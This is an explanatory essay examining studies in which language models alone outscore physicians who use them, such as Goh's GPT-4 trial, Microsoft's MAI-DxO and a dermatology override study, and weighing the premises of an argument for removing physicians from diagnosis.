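# If AI Alone Diagnoses Better Than Physicians Using It, Should Physicians Be Removed from Diagnosis?

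## What is being argued, and what a physician contributes to a diagnosis

Diagnosis means finding out which disease or injury explains a patient's symptoms. Physicians can now get help from large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, which produce a list of likely diseases from a written description of the patient. In several experiments, a model working alone has done better than physicians using one. One would expect the opposite, since a physician can keep the model's good answers and throw out the bad ones. In a 2024 trial, according to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, a model working alone scored 92 percent on diagnostic cases, physicians who could consult it scored 76 percent, and physicians with only their usual resources scored 74 percent. If that pattern holds in ordinary practice, a physician's involvement makes the diagnosis worse, and some writers have concluded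 that physicians should give up diagnosis.

The comparison is between the *model alone* and the *assisted physician*. The model alone is a language model that answers a case without a physician changing its answer, though someone may have prepared the case. The assisted physician can consult the model but gives the final answer.

### What a language model does with a case

Developers build a large language model by training a program on an enormous amount of text until it predicts the next word or word fragment well. To produce an answer, the program calculates the probability of each possible next fragment, adds one of the likely ones to the text, and repeats the process. If the text describes a 60-year-old man with crushing chest pain that spreads to his left arm, "heart attack" is a very probable continuation, because the two appear together so often in the training texts. Further training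 makes the program follow instructions, and many newer models write out intermediate working before the final answer. The result can look much like a physician's notes, with a ranked list of diseases, points for and against each, and a suggested next test.

The model works from whatever someone gives it, usually text and sometimes images. It cannot press on the man's abdomen or notice that he is sweating. In many experiments the text is a *vignette*, a patient case that clinicians have selected and edited to test diagnostic reasoning. So someone has already asked the questions, decided which answers matter and put them into medical language.

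### How physicians reach a diagnosis

Outside an experiment, that preparation is much of the physician's job. *Improving Diagnosis in Health Care* (2015), a report from the National Academies, the main scientific advisory body in the United States, describes diagnosis as a cycle. The clinician gathers information, interprets it, forms a working diagnosis, checks whether the information is sufficient, and repeats the cycle if it isn't. The information comes from the history (the patient's own account, drawn out by questions), the physical examination, tests, and referral to other clinicians.

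The working diagnosis may be a single disease or a list of conditions that could each explain the patient's symptoms, which physicians call a *differential diagnosis*. For the man with chest pain, the list would include a heart attack, a blood clot in the lung, a tear in the aorta, acid reflux and a strained muscle. An electrocardiogram (a tracing of the heart's electrical activity) and a blood test for damaged heart muscle will make some of these more likely and others less likely. Once one or two remain, the physician checks whether the leading candidate accounts for all the signs and fits this patient. Treatment often starts before anyone is certain, and its effect is further evidence. If the pain comes back despite the antacid, reflux becomes less likely.

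Tests do not remove the need for the earlier steps, because the meaning of a result depends on how likely the disease was beforehand. Suppose 1 in 1,000 people like the patient have an infection, and a test detects nearly every case but also wrongly flags 1 in 100 healthy people. About 11 of every 1,000 of these people will test positive, and only one of them will be infected. Someone who tests positive after a known exposure is much more likely to be infected, and the physician learns of the exposure by asking.

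Benseñor (2003), in *Do you believe in the power of clinical examination?*, collected the classic attempts to measure how much of a diagnosis comes from asking the patient questions. Hampton and colleagues credited the history with 82.5 percent of diagnoses among 80 patients in 1975, Sandler credited it with 56 percent among 630 patients in 1979, and Peterson and colleagues credited it with 76 percent in an American outpatient clinic in 1992. In Peterson's study, the physical examination accounted for another 12 percent and laboratory tests for about 10 percent, according to *Clinical Skill*, a later review. These studies predate much of today's imaging and their figures vary widely, but all three found that the history contributed the most to diagnosis.

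A language model depends on the same material. In *Importance of Patient History in Artificial Intelligence–Assisted Medical Diagnosis*, a small study with 30 vignettes, ChatGPT correctly diagnosed 76.6 percent of cases from the history alone and 93.3 percent when given all the case information. The likeness to Peterson's 76 percent is probably a coincidence. The histories ChatGPT received were complete and tidy. Gilbert + Tobin reports that accuracy fell, in some cases from 82 to 63 percent, when Johri, Rajpurkar and colleagues had models conduct the interview themselves. Newer models have since replaced the ones they tested, so the size of the drop may be out of date, but models still depend on good facts.

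### Three answers to the puzzle

One response is to let the model make an *autonomous diagnosis*, which takes effect before any clinician reviews the case, if one ever does. The medical researchers Rajpurkar and Topol suggest a limited version in a newspaper essay that Gilbert + Tobin summarises. AI could handle certain routine work independently, such as normal chest X-rays, while physicians take the complex and unusual cases. Regulators have begun to prepare for something broader. According to KFF's *Rules Governing Human Oversight of AI in Health Care*, the federation of US state medical boards convened a group in October 2026 to draft recommendations on systems that diagnose or prescribe with little or no direct supervision.

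Others would have physicians oversee the model instead of reasoning through each case from the beginning. Physicians would check its conclusions or look closely at the cases it flags as doubtful. On this view, assisted physicians did poorly because nobody had worked out how to divide the work, so they did the whole job themselves and consulted the model as a supplement.

Under the most conservative answer, the physician makes the final decision in every case and the model acts as an adviser. The American Medical Association (AMA), which represents US physicians across specialties, holds that AI should assist physicians under their oversight and not make decisions autonomously. The American College of Physicians (ACP), the professional body for internal medicine, holds that AI should complement rather than replace clinicians' reasoning and decisions, as Daneshvar, Pandita and colleagues wrote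 in *Artificial Intelligence in the Provision of Health Care* (2024).

Neither position depends on physicians being more accurate. Daneshvar and colleagues grant that AI tools may in some instances outperform clinicians, but they worry that incomplete or flawed data will lead to flawed output that misleads physicians. They also report that people tend to trust automated systems too much, that experts do so as readily as beginners, and that training hardly helps, which makes physicians a doubtful safeguard against that danger. The ACP kept its position in a newer ethics paper, announced in ACP (2026). The AMA's position is more flexible. Its non-binding framework of October 2026, quoted by Kallur in *American Medical Association Releases AI Governance Framework*, states that "clinical authority should be earned through evidence and maintained through demonstrated performance". Under that principle,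 a system with good enough evidence could eventually work with less supervision.

People who argue about these answers often use the vocabulary of loops:

- *Human in the loop*: a person must approve each decision before it takes effect. An electrocardiograph prints a suggested reading above the tracing, and a physician confirms or corrects it before anyone acts on it. The AMA also applies the phrase to insurers, whose software may recommend refusing payment; its policy, described in AMA's *With AI increasingly part of care, transparency and quality are musts*, is that a physician makes the final call.
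- *Human on the loop*: the system acts, and a person monitors it and can intervene. An automated insulin pump reads a glucose sensor and adjusts the dose by itself, while the patient keeps an eye on the readings and can switch it off.
- *Autonomous*: no clinician reviews the case before the decision takes effect. A public defibrillator analyses the heart rhythm of someone who has collapsed and determines whether to allow a shock, and no clinician reads the tracing first.

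These labels describe who may intervene and when, but not how well they do it. A physician who approves every answer without reading it is formally in the loop, but the patient still receives an autonomous diagnosis.

### Five jobs a physician may do

A physician contributes at least five different things to a diagnosis, and could do some of them well and others badly. Much of the disagreement comes from treating these contributions as one.

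Someone has to supply the facts of the case by questioning and examining the patient and choosing what to write down. The wording matters as well as the content. Gourabathina and colleagues altered case descriptions in ways that should make no medical difference, such as adding typing errors or stray spaces or changing the tone. Gilbert + Tobin reports that about 7 percent of the models' recommendations changed from seeking medical help to managing at home.

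A physician can catch the model's errors case by case through an *override*, which means rejecting the model's answer in favour of another. An override can produce a *rescue*, where the model was wrong and the physician ends up right, or a *spoiled answer*, where the model was right and the assisted physician ends up wrong. *Automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's advice when it is wrong, reduces the number of rescues. *Algorithm aversion*, the tendency to reject a machine's advice even when it is known to be more accurate, leads to more spoiled answers. Because these tendencies are opposites, warning physicians against one can easily make the other worse.

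**Answering for the outcome.** A patient harmed by a wrong diagnosis needs someone who must explain it, pay for it and perhaps lose a licence over it. That is usually the physician now, but it doesn't have to be. The American Medical Association, which represents physicians, accepts that others can do part of this job. One of its principles, reprinted by Nashville Medical News, holds that developers of autonomous clinical systems must accept liability for misdiagnosis that results directly from their systems.

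**Monitoring the whole system and stopping it.** Suppose a software update doubles a model's error rate from 2 to 4 percent. A physician who sees 20 of its diagnoses a week goes from about two errors in five weeks to about four, which is easy to mistake for chance. A hospital group with 5,000 diagnoses a week goes from about 100 errors a week to 200, which anyone keeping count will notice. Monitoring at this scale requires records, statistics and the authority to switch the system off. Physicians may be the right people to do it, but not at the bedside. The AMA's *The Physician's Role in the Digital and AI Era of Medicine* (2026) lists this stewardship separately from clinical judgement.

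**Dealing with the patient as a person.** Somebody has to tell a patient that he has cancer, find out what he fears and wants, and decide with him what to do next. This overlaps with supplying the facts, since people tell more to someone they trust. KFF reports that recent polling suggests more adults are open to AI in health care if a human conducts a final review. This is evidence about what patients will accept, but it doesn't show whether the review improves the diagnosis.

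Several of these jobs require a physician who can still diagnose. *Deskilling* is the loss of a skill by people who let a machine do the work. In a survey by the AMA (2026), 81 percent of physicians used AI in their practices and 88 percent were concerned about skill loss. Concern is weak evidence of loss, and the most common uses in the survey were summarising research and writing up care, which only partly use diagnostic skill.

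### What a higher score can settle

A score on vignettes is direct evidence about only one of the five jobs, catching errors. Vignettes give both sides the same facts, so they don't test how well either side obtains them. They also involve no patient and no legal liability for a wrong answer, and a single round of cases can't show whether a system gets worse after an update.

On catching errors the arithmetic is simple. Let the model alone be right on *M* cases, and let the assisted physician rescue *R* and spoil *S*. The assisted physician is then right on

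*M* + *R* − *S*

cases, and beats the model only if rescues outnumber spoiled answers. With invented numbers: if the model is right on 90 cases of 100, and the physician rescues 3 and spoils 15, the assisted physician is right on 78. The difference in scores gives *S* − *R* and nothing more. It leaves open why the answers were lost. The physician may have seen the right answer and rejected it, or may have put the question so badly that the right answer never appeared.

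A higher score for the model also doesn't show that the physician has nothing to offer. Suppose the model is wrong on 10 cases of 100 and an unaided physician is wrong on 25. If their mistakes were independent, both would be wrong on two or three cases, and the physician would know the right answer to seven or eight of the model's ten failures. If both fail on the same hard cases, the physician might know none of them. The averages are 90 and 75 either way. The two situations differ in *error overlap*, which is how often physician and model are wrong on the same cases, compared with what chance would give. Even with little overlap, the physician has to recognise which ten cases the model got wrong.

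### The argument for removal

*Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?* makes a forceful case for taking physicians out of the decision. The essay was published in the medical journal *JAMA* in August 2026. Some of the premises below are claims the essay makes, and others are steps that the conclusion needs.

1. On the same written cases, the model alone is right more often than physicians are, with or without its help.
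2. When physicians override the model, they spoil more answers than they rescue.
3. Physicians' independent opinions contain nothing that a better method of combining them with the model's could put to use.
4. Physicians do not reliably notice when the model is wrong.
5. Moving physicians from reasoning to review does not repair this.
6. The model keeps its lead with real patients, whose facts someone must first obtain.
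7. People or institutions other than the treating physician can answer for errors, and can watch the system and stop it.
8. The lead will last, because models improve while physicians' skills decline.

Therefore physicians should leave diagnosis to the model.

Each premise can be false even if the others are true. Someone who wants physicians to become reviewers can accept the first two and reject the fifth, while someone who wants the physician to keep the final decision is more likely to dispute the fourth, sixth or seventh. Even if all eight are true, the conclusion also requires a value judgement that the extra correct diagnoses outweigh whatever patients lose when nobody who has met them decides. That judgement depends on which diagnoses are gained as well as how many, since missing a heart attack does far more harm than mislabelling several rashes.

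## The GPT-4 trial and later studies in which the model alone scored highest

The scores of 92, 76 and 74 percent come from *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo et al., 2024), a randomised trial that tested whether giving physicians a chatbot improves their diagnostic reasoning. The researchers added the model alone as a secondary comparison and describe its lead over the physicians as unexpected.

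In late 2023, researchers recruited 50 US physicians through three academic medical centres. Twenty-six were attendings, who have finished their training, and 24 were residents, who are still training. Half, chosen at random, could use OpenAI's language model GPT-4 alongside their usual resources, such as Google and the medical reference UpToDate. The other half had only the usual resources. Everyone had an hour for up to six vignettes and was told to put the quality of the answers ahead of finishing. The median participant completed five.

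The vignettes described actual patients and gave the history, examination findings and test results from the first evaluation. They came from a set of 105 cases that dates from a 1994 study of diagnostic software. The set had never been released, so GPT-4 could not have learned the answers in training. Four physicians on the team chose the six used, avoiding exceedingly rare cases and those with few plausible diagnoses. The team also replaced terms that would point an expert towards particular diseases, so "livedo reticularis" became a purple, red, lacy rash.

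Physicians with GPT-4 scored a median of 76 percent per case, and physicians without it scored 74 percent. After adjusting for differences between participants and between cases, the researchers estimated the benefit at two points, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −4 to 8. The data are roughly consistent with anything from slight harm to a fairly useful gain. They don't establish that GPT-4 fails to help physicians, but they make a gain close to GPT-4's own lead unlikely.

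### How the model alone reached 92 percent

To test the model alone, the researchers wrote a prompt containing the whole vignette and the questions the physicians had to answer, and gradually refined its wording. One researcher then ran the prompt three times on each of the six cases and did not edit the output. The graders scored these 18 answers mixed in with the physicians' answers, without knowing which group each came from.

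GPT-4's eighteen answers cover only six cases, so they are weaker evidence than their number suggests. Running the same prompt again shows how much the model's answers vary, but not how well it would do on a new case. The analysis therefore treats GPT-4 as a single participant with three attempts at each case. The model's estimated lead over the unassisted physicians was 16 points, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 2 to 30, so the true lead could be anywhere from too small to matter much to enormous.

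The argument for removal depends on how GPT-4 alone compares with the *assisted* physicians. Goh and colleagues write that GPT-4 did significantly better than both groups, and its median score of 92 was higher than the assisted physicians' 76, but the significance test they report compares GPT-4 only with the unassisted group.

Physicians may also have received worse answers from GPT-4 than the researchers did, so the gap doesn't show that they rejected good ones. They typed their own questions, and nobody trained them. Sixteen of the 25 used such chatbots less than once a month, and five of those had never tried one. If a physician asks only what can cause a lacy rash and failing kidneys, GPT-4 doesn't receive the patient's age, medicines or blood results, and its answer may well be worse than the one the researchers got by entering everything.

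Goh and colleagues suggest that the gap may exist partly because GPT-4's output is sensitive to how the prompt is worded. They propose teaching physicians to write better prompts or building ready-made prompts into hospital software. A later trial tested a redesigned workflow. If their explanation is right, GPT-4's 92 percent score is partly due to the people who gave it the full case text and careful instructions.

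### What the scoring rewards

GPT-4 earned 92 percent of the available points on a form, which does not mean that it diagnosed 92 percent of patients correctly. The form comes from structured reflection, a teaching method in which physicians write down their reasoning so that they have to consider alternatives. Participants listed three possible diagnoses, the findings for and against each, a final diagnosis, and up to three next steps, such as further tests. A plausible diagnosis earned one point, and the supporting and opposing findings earned up to two points each. The best final diagnosis earned two points, as did each correct next step, so the next steps together could be worth three times as much as the final diagnosis.

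This scoring can rank a wrong diagnosis above a correct one, as an invented case shows. A man with chest pain is having a heart attack. One physician lists only a heart attack, gives the evidence for it and orders an electrocardiogram. She gets seven points: one for a plausible diagnosis, two for the supporting findings, two for the final diagnosis and two for the test. Another physician lists a heart attack, a torn aorta and acid reflux, proposes three sensible tests, and wrongly settles on reflux. He already has nine points from the list and the tests alone.

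GPT-4 is well suited to such a form because it fills in every box at length. A physician with an hour for six cases may know that a finding counts against reflux but not write it down, and a blank box earns no points. Some of GPT-4's lead may therefore come from more thorough written answers, although the trial doesn't show how much.

The researchers also compared the two groups of physicians on the final diagnosis alone. The odds of a more correct diagnosis were 1.4 times as high with GPT-4 (95 percent confidence interval 0.7 to 2.8), or 1.9 times as high (0.9 to 4.0) when they counted partly correct answers as correct. Both intervals include no effect, so this isn't proof of a benefit, but GPT-4 may have helped physicians name the disease more than the two-point difference in total score suggests.

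In *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2024) found a similar split between how well a model documents its reasoning and how good its diagnoses are. They gave 20 teaching cases to o1-preview, an OpenAI model newer than GPT-4, and graded how well it set out its reasoning at four stages of each case. It got a perfect mark on 78 of 80 answers, compared with 28 of 80 for attendings. They also checked whether its first list of possible diagnoses included those that would be dangerous to miss. On this measure, o1-preview did not do significantly better than attendings or residents. The second comparison used only 18 cases, so it could have missed a moderate advantage, but it showed no gap close to the size of the first.

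Goh and colleagues warn against taking their result as a reason to use language models for diagnosis without physician oversight. Because the cases were already prepared, the trial didn't test interviewing the patient, collecting the data, or the physician's knowledge of the setting. A higher score for reasoning on written cases also doesn't establish that patients would fare better.

### Records from an emergency department

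Brodeur and colleagues partly answered that objection by using hospital records instead of edited cases. Their study appeared in *Science* in April 2026, with the word "superhuman" no longer in the title. They randomly selected patients who had made emergency visits to Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston over two weeks and were then admitted. OpenAI's o1, the full version of o1-preview, listed up to five likely diagnoses at triage, when a nurse decides how urgently the patient needs a physician, again after the emergency physician's evaluation, and again on admission. Two attending physicians made their own lists from the same text.

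Two other physicians then graded all the lists. When asked whether a person or a program had written a list, they chose "can't tell" more than 80 percent of the time, so a preference for either is unlikely to explain the result.

Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model* reports that o1 identified the correct diagnosis at triage in 67 percent of 76 patients, compared with 55 and 50 percent for the two attending physicians. With so few patients, each percentage has a sampling error of roughly 11 points either way, and two physicians are a small sample of the profession. In the 2024 preprint, which had 79 patients, o1's lead over the better physician narrowed from 11 points at triage to 4 on admission, when more information was available.

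These records are messier than vignettes, but they include conclusions that clinicians reached after seeing the patient. According to the preprint, the triage text included the nurse's presumptive diagnosis, the next stage included the emergency physician's explanation of the decisions made, and the admission notes included an assessment and a plan. The two attendings read the same conclusions as o1, so the comparison is fair, but the scores don't show what o1 could do if no clinician had written anything.

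The attendings were also internal medicine specialists giving a second opinion from text, rather than emergency physicians treating someone in front of them. For this reason, Gustavo Carneiro, one of the experts the Science Media Centre consulted, objects to the press release's claim that the model beat doctors at emergency room decisions. Another, Wei Xing, points out that the study does not analyze where the model fails. If its errors cluster among elderly patients or people who don't speak English, the average would not show this. Because every patient in the sample was ill enough to stay in hospital, the experiment also could not measure how often o1 would raise a false alarm about someone who could have gone home.

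The same team gave o1-preview the six vignettes from Goh's trial. It scored a median of 97 percent, compared with GPT-4's 92. Its estimated lead over unassisted physicians was 20 points, with a confidence interval from −0.4 to 41. By the usual convention that lead is not statistically significant, although GPT-4's smaller lead was. This difference in significance should carry little weight, because six cases are too few to measure the gap between model and physicians well.

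Five further vignettes tested decisions about what to do next for a patient instead of diagnosis. In the earlier trial that supplied them, physicians with GPT-4 scored 41 percent, GPT-4 alone scored 42 percent, and physicians without it scored 34 percent. On the same five cases, o1-preview scored 86 percent. TechTarget's *AI outperforms docs on clinical reasoning, but not ready for solo work* reports o1-preview's lead over the physicians with GPT-4 as 41.9 points. Those physicians had an older and much weaker model, so the result doesn't show how physicians with o1-preview would have done.

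Brodeur and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only text, whereas clinicians also use what they see and hear. Their cases came from internal and emergency medicine and covered six kinds of reasoning out of dozens. They call the emergency department experiment a proof of concept, because decisions there often concern who needs treatment first, who should be admitted and what to do immediately, more than the exact diagnosis. Brodeur added in a press release that a model could get the diagnosis right and still suggest unnecessary tests that expose the patient to harm.

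Adam Rodman, one of the study's senior authors, goes further in an interview with Narang, *Can Humanlike Reasoning Be Replicated in Large Language Models for Clinical Decision-Making?* He thinks the models are very good at putting together information that a physician has gathered, or at collecting it from a patient in conversation, but not at all good at the rest, such as examining the patient, hearing the hesitation in a voice, or phoning other people to find out what happened. The study did not measure this, but Rodman is an experienced physician and his own results favour the model.

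### Making the model ask for the facts

Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025) argue in *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* that complete write-ups can make a model look more competent than it is. A model that receives all the information at once has no opportunity to make mistakes such as settling on an answer before the key test is done or ordering useless scans.

The team, from Microsoft, therefore rebuilt 304 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, which publishes difficult cases for teaching. The participant, human or machine, starts with two or three sentences about the patient and can then ask a question, order a test or commit to a diagnosis. A second language model, called the Gatekeeper, holds the full case and reveals a finding only in answer to a specific request. In pilot runs it replied "not available" when the published case didn't mention a test, but participants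 could tell from this that they were on the wrong track, so the team changed it to invent a plausible result instead. Another model then judged the final diagnosis, which counted as correct if it would have led to much the same treatment as the true one.

Microsoft's own system, MAI-DxO, is an *orchestrator*, a program that directs an existing language model through a set procedure. It makes the model play a panel of five physicians. One keeps a ranked list of diagnoses, one chooses tests, one argues against the leading diagnosis, one tracks the cost and one checks the work for consistency. In one case, a man in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitiser. Without the orchestrator, OpenAI's o3 model settled on antibiotic poisoning, ordered tests including a brain scan, and got the diagnosis wrong after spending $3,431. With the orchestrator, the panel considered poisons available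 in a hospital, asked the patient about hand sanitiser, and confirmed the diagnosis for $795.

| Who made the diagnosis | Correct diagnoses | Average cost per case (US dollars) |
|---|---|---|
| 21 physicians | 19.9% | 2,963 |
| GPT-4o | 49.3% | 2,745 |
| o3 | 78.6% | 7,850 |
| MAI-DxO using o3, with a cost limit | 79.9% | about 2,400 |
| MAI-DxO using o3, without a cost limit | 81.9% | 4,735 |
| Several MAI-DxO panels combined, using o3 | 85.5% | 7,184 |

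The physicians worked on only the 56 most recent cases, while the figures for the models cover all 304. The models tended to do slightly better on those 56, so the difference in cases doesn't explain the gap. Memorised answers are also unlikely to explain it, because the journal published most of the 56 after the models' training data ended.

The rules for the physicians matter more. All 21 were generalists, 17 of them in primary care, and Nori and colleagues told them not to use search engines, language models or other outside sources. This was reasonable, because a search could have turned up the published case with its answer. But a family physician who meets a baffling illness in practice looks things up, asks colleagues and refers the patient to a specialist. The researchers acknowledge this and ask whether such a system should be compared with a single physician or a whole hospital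 team. The 20 percent measures how well generalists diagnose some of the hardest cases in medicine from memory, so it isn't an estimate of how often physicians diagnose correctly in general.

The experiment is better evidence about the models. They remained highly accurate when they had to choose the questions themselves, which no test with a complete vignette can show. Their accuracy also depended heavily on what they found out. Off-the-shelf models that ordered few tests were right in 30 to 50 percent of cases, and those that ordered many were right in 70 to 79 percent, though part of that difference comes from stronger models ordering more tests.

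The Gatekeeper, though, answers any precise question in clinical language, whereas real patients may forget, misunderstand or get frightened. Every case also had a serious and interesting diagnosis, so the study could not measure how often the system would find a disease in a healthy person. No group of physicians worked with MAI-DxO, so the results only compare the system with unaided physicians.

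### Agents in a simulated hospital

Two papers in *Nature* in June 2026 studied AI that runs a case rather than answering questions. *Towards autonomous medical artificial intelligence agents* (Ferber, Hilgers and colleagues, 2026) describes MIRA, an *agent*, meaning a program that uses a language model to carry out a series of actions. MIRA works inside a sealed copy of an electronic health record. It questions a simulated patient, orders and interprets tests, makes a diagnosis, and writes prescriptions and admission plans. The patient is a second program that answers from the notes on a real emergency department visit.

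On 311 of these cases, MIRA was right 87.8 percent of the time, according to The Decoder's *AI systems rival doctors in new Nature studies*. Experienced specialists working under the same conditions were right 78.1 percent of the time, and a mixed group of specialists and residents 71.1 percent. MIRA's accuracy varied widely by disease, with 98.6 percent for appendicitis but only 72.4 percent for pneumonia. Blinded reviewers found no dangerous drug interactions in MIRA's plans.

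This is a fairer comparison than Microsoft's, since the physicians included specialists and the cases were not puzzles chosen for a journal. It still has problems, most of which the authors raise. The records are freely available, so the underlying models may have seen some of them in training. The physicians worked in the German emergency system, where practices differ from those in other countries. The simulated patient may have given tidier answers than real emergency patients do. The cases fell into only eight disease categories, while a patient arriving at an emergency department could have almost anything.

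The other system, Google's AMIE, manages patients over several visits. Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that AMIE did as well as 21 primary care physicians in management reasoning across 100 scenarios, and that its treatments were more precise and it followed guidelines more closely. Actors played the patients over text chat. Reviewers rated AMIE's overall first-visit plan appropriate in 95 percent of cases, compared with 72 percent for the physicians. Julie Jacko, a professor of health informatics quoted by The Decoder, said many of the advantages were in the plans' precision and completeness rather than in clear differences in clinical correctness. Goh's rubric also makes it hard to tell whether higher scores reflect more correct answers or only more precise and complete ones.

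Neither team claims that its system is ready to work alone. The AMIE developers say theirs is not ready for use in practice. Jakob Kather, whose group co-developed MIRA, compares such agents to an aircraft's autopilot and expects physicians to keep ultimate responsibility. In *Agentic AI Comes to Medicine*, Topol also regards the findings as preliminary and some way from real-world medicine.

Other results vary with the kind of case. For rare diseases, Labmedica's *AI Model Outperforms Clinicians in Rare Disease Detection* reports that a system called DeepRare put the right diagnosis first in 64.4 percent of cases, against 54.6 percent for physicians. Physicians and models both score near the maximum on easier cases. In *Artificial intelligence vs. emergency physicians*, expert physicians diagnosed 92 percent of emergency cases correctly and three versions of ChatGPT between 97 and 99 percent,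 but the researchers saw no clear evidence that the models were better diagnosticians. M3 Global Research describes a 2026 study by Rao and colleagues in which models tended to settle on a diagnosis too early when several remained possible. Nori and colleagues suspected that complete vignettes hide this weakness.

All these models were old by the time the results appeared. MIRA runs on GPT-4o and o1-preview, and AMIE runs on a version of Google's Gemini that newer versions have surpassed. When Google's researchers put a newer Gemini into AMIE, the advantage of their elaborate design over the plain model almost disappeared. A current model would therefore probably score higher on the same cases. It is unclear how much it would help a physician who consults it, so the gap between the model alone and a physician using it could either widen or close.

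### Which premises the scores support

The first premise of the argument for removal was that, on the same written cases, the model alone is right more often than physicians, whether or not they use it. The claim that it outperforms physicians who don't use it is now well supported. Different teams have found this with different models, using vignettes, hospital records and cases that reveal their facts step by step. The model's lead tends to be larger when cases are hard or information is limited. Its overall size is much less certain, because each estimate depends on which cases the researchers chose and what they let the physicians consult.

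The evidence that AI alone diagnoses better than physicians using it is weaker than the evidence that it beats physicians working without it. Among these studies, only Goh's trial had physicians diagnose with a model's help and also scored that model alone. The trial used six cases and a rubric that gave few points for the diagnosis itself, and its physicians may never have seen the answers that earned the model 92 percent.

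These scores can't test the second premise, that overrides introduce more errors than they correct, because they don't record what the model told a physician and what the physician did with it. They don't settle the third premise either, that physicians' independent opinions have nothing to add, because averages don't show how often physicians and the model make the same errors. In the *Science* study, for instance, o1 got 25 patients wrong at triage, but the percentages don't show how many of those at least one attending got right. These experiments also didn't test whether physicians notice a model's mistakes, or whether they are better at reviewing a diagnosis than at reasoning their way to one.

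The sixth premise is that the models' lead holds with real patients. The Microsoft and *Nature* studies make this somewhat more plausible because their systems had to ask for the facts, but they asked simulated patients or a program that held the case file. Only studies with actual patients can test the premise. The seventh premise involves liability and the power to stop a system, and none of these studies addresses either. The eighth premise is that the lead will last, and there is evidence that the models are improving. On the same 70 journal cases, GPT-4's list contained the right diagnosis or something very close to it 73 percent of the time, and o1-preview's did 89 percent of the time. The premise also requires physicians' own skills to decline, and none of these studies followed physicians over time.

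## A dermatology study: what physicians' overrides cost and what they save

To tell whether overrides introduce more errors than they correct, researchers need to know the physician's initial diagnosis, the model's answer, and the physician's diagnosis after seeing that answer. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, recorded all three for 736 decisions by 46 physicians who see patients with skin disease. The physicians were right 70.8 percent of the time on their own and 82.6 percent after seeing the model's answer. The model alone would have been right 87.5 percent of the time.

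### How the study worked

The researchers built a system called CORA that answers dermatology questions and cites its sources. One language model searches a library of clinical guidelines and a standard textbook, then checks whether the passages it finds are enough to answer the question. If they aren't, it rewords the search and tries again, up to twice. The ten most relevant passages then go to another model, Llama-4 Scout, which picks an answer and lists the passages it used. OpenAI's GPT-5 did better in the same system, but a hospital can run Llama-4 Scout on its own computers and keep patient data on site.

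The physicians came from 21 countries. All but three had finished their specialist training, and 20 had at least ten years of experience since then. Each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. For each question, they first chose an answer alone, then saw CORA's answer with the passages it cited and judged whether each passage supported that answer. They could then keep their original answer or change it. The researchers asked the physicians not to look anything up and never told them whether an answer was correct. The invitation did not mention that CORA would sometimes be wrong.

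This design avoids one uncertainty in Goh's trial, where physicians may never have seen GPT-4's best answers. Chanda's physicians all saw CORA's answer, so any whose final answer differed had rejected it.

### Counting rescues and spoiled answers

Chanda and colleagues note that the assisted physicians did not exceed CORA's own score on the 736 decisions. They do not report that score, but it can be calculated from their counts. The physicians' first answers were right on 521 decisions and wrong on 215. CORA was wrong on 48 of the 521 and right on 171 of the 215, so it was right on 473 + 171 = 644 decisions, or 87.5 percent, and wrong on 92.

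| Physician's first answer | CORA's answer | Decisions | Physician right at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 473 | 467 |
| Right | Wrong | 48 | 31 |
| Wrong | Right | 171 | 110 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 44 | 0 |
| Total | | 736 | 608 |

The total of 608 matches the published 82.6 percent. Other figures in the paper confirm the model's score. Three physicians each judged the citations on 192 of the questions. CORA was right on 92.9 percent of the 154 questions where at least two of them found a supporting citation, and on 65.8 percent of the other 38. Together that makes 168 of 192, again 87.5 percent.

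The physicians gave the right final answer in 31 of the 92 cases that CORA got wrong, but a wrong one in 67 of the 644 it got right. In 61 of those 67 cases, they kept a wrong first answer after seeing CORA's right one. In the other six, which may have been slips, they changed a right first answer that matched CORA's. They finished with 608 right answers, 36 fewer than CORA.

If an override were as likely to correct a wrong diagnosis as to spoil a right one, chance would produce a split as uneven as 31 to 67 less than once in a thousand tries. The true odds are less extreme because the same physicians and questions recur in the data, but chance is still a poor explanation for the gap.

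All 31 rescues came from physicians who had the right answer before they saw CORA's. In the 44 cases where the physician and CORA were both wrong at first, no physician then found the right answer. The researchers acknowledge that, because every physician answered alone first and with CORA second, some of the improvement might have come from thinking again. But if a second look had helped much, physicians should have corrected a few of those 44 answers.

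### When overriding pays

The result can be put in a form that applies to any model and any group of physicians. Let *e* be the share of cases the model gets wrong, *r* the share of those errors that physicians rescue, and *s* the share of the model's right answers that they spoil. The assisted physicians' accuracy minus the model's is then

*e* × *r* − (1 − *e*) × *s*.

In this study, *e* was 12.5 percent (92 of 736), *r* was 33.7 percent (31 of 92), and *s* was 10.4 percent (67 of 644). Rescues added 4.2 percentage points and spoiled answers subtracted 9.1, for a net loss of 4.9 points.

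The two rates do not count equally, because CORA is right far more often than it is wrong. These physicians corrected one in three of its errors and changed only one in ten of its right answers to wrong ones, yet they were less accurate overall than CORA alone. At the same correction rate, they could have changed at most 4.8 percent of its right answers, or about one in 21, and still matched its accuracy.

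A better model makes this harder. In the table, the rescue rate stays at 33.7 percent and only the model's error rate changes. The 7 percent error rate is CORA's with GPT-5 on a larger set of multiple-choice questions, and the 38 percent rate is roughly CORA's with Llama-4 on open-ended questions from recent case reports.

| Model's error rate | Largest share of right answers physicians can spoil and still break even | Change in accuracy if they spoil 10.4% |
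|---|---|---|
| 38% | 21% | +6.4 points |
| 12.5% (this study) | 4.8% | −4.9 points |
| 7% | 2.5% | −7.3 points |
| 2% | 0.7% | −9.5 points |

If the AI's error rate were 2 percent, physicians' overrides would lower accuracy if they changed more than about one in 145 of its right answers to wrong ones. Even if physicians corrected all of the AI's errors, the limit would be only about one in 50.

These figures are illustrations, not forecasts, because the rates would not stay fixed. Physicians would probably find the case reports harder too, and a very good model's remaining errors may be ones that physicians can't spot. Physicians might also defer more to a model with a long record of being right, and so overturn fewer of its correct answers. But the table shows that the same behaviour can raise accuracy with a weak model and lower it with a strong one. At the rates in this study, overriding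 raises accuracy only if the model is wrong on more than about 24 percent of cases.

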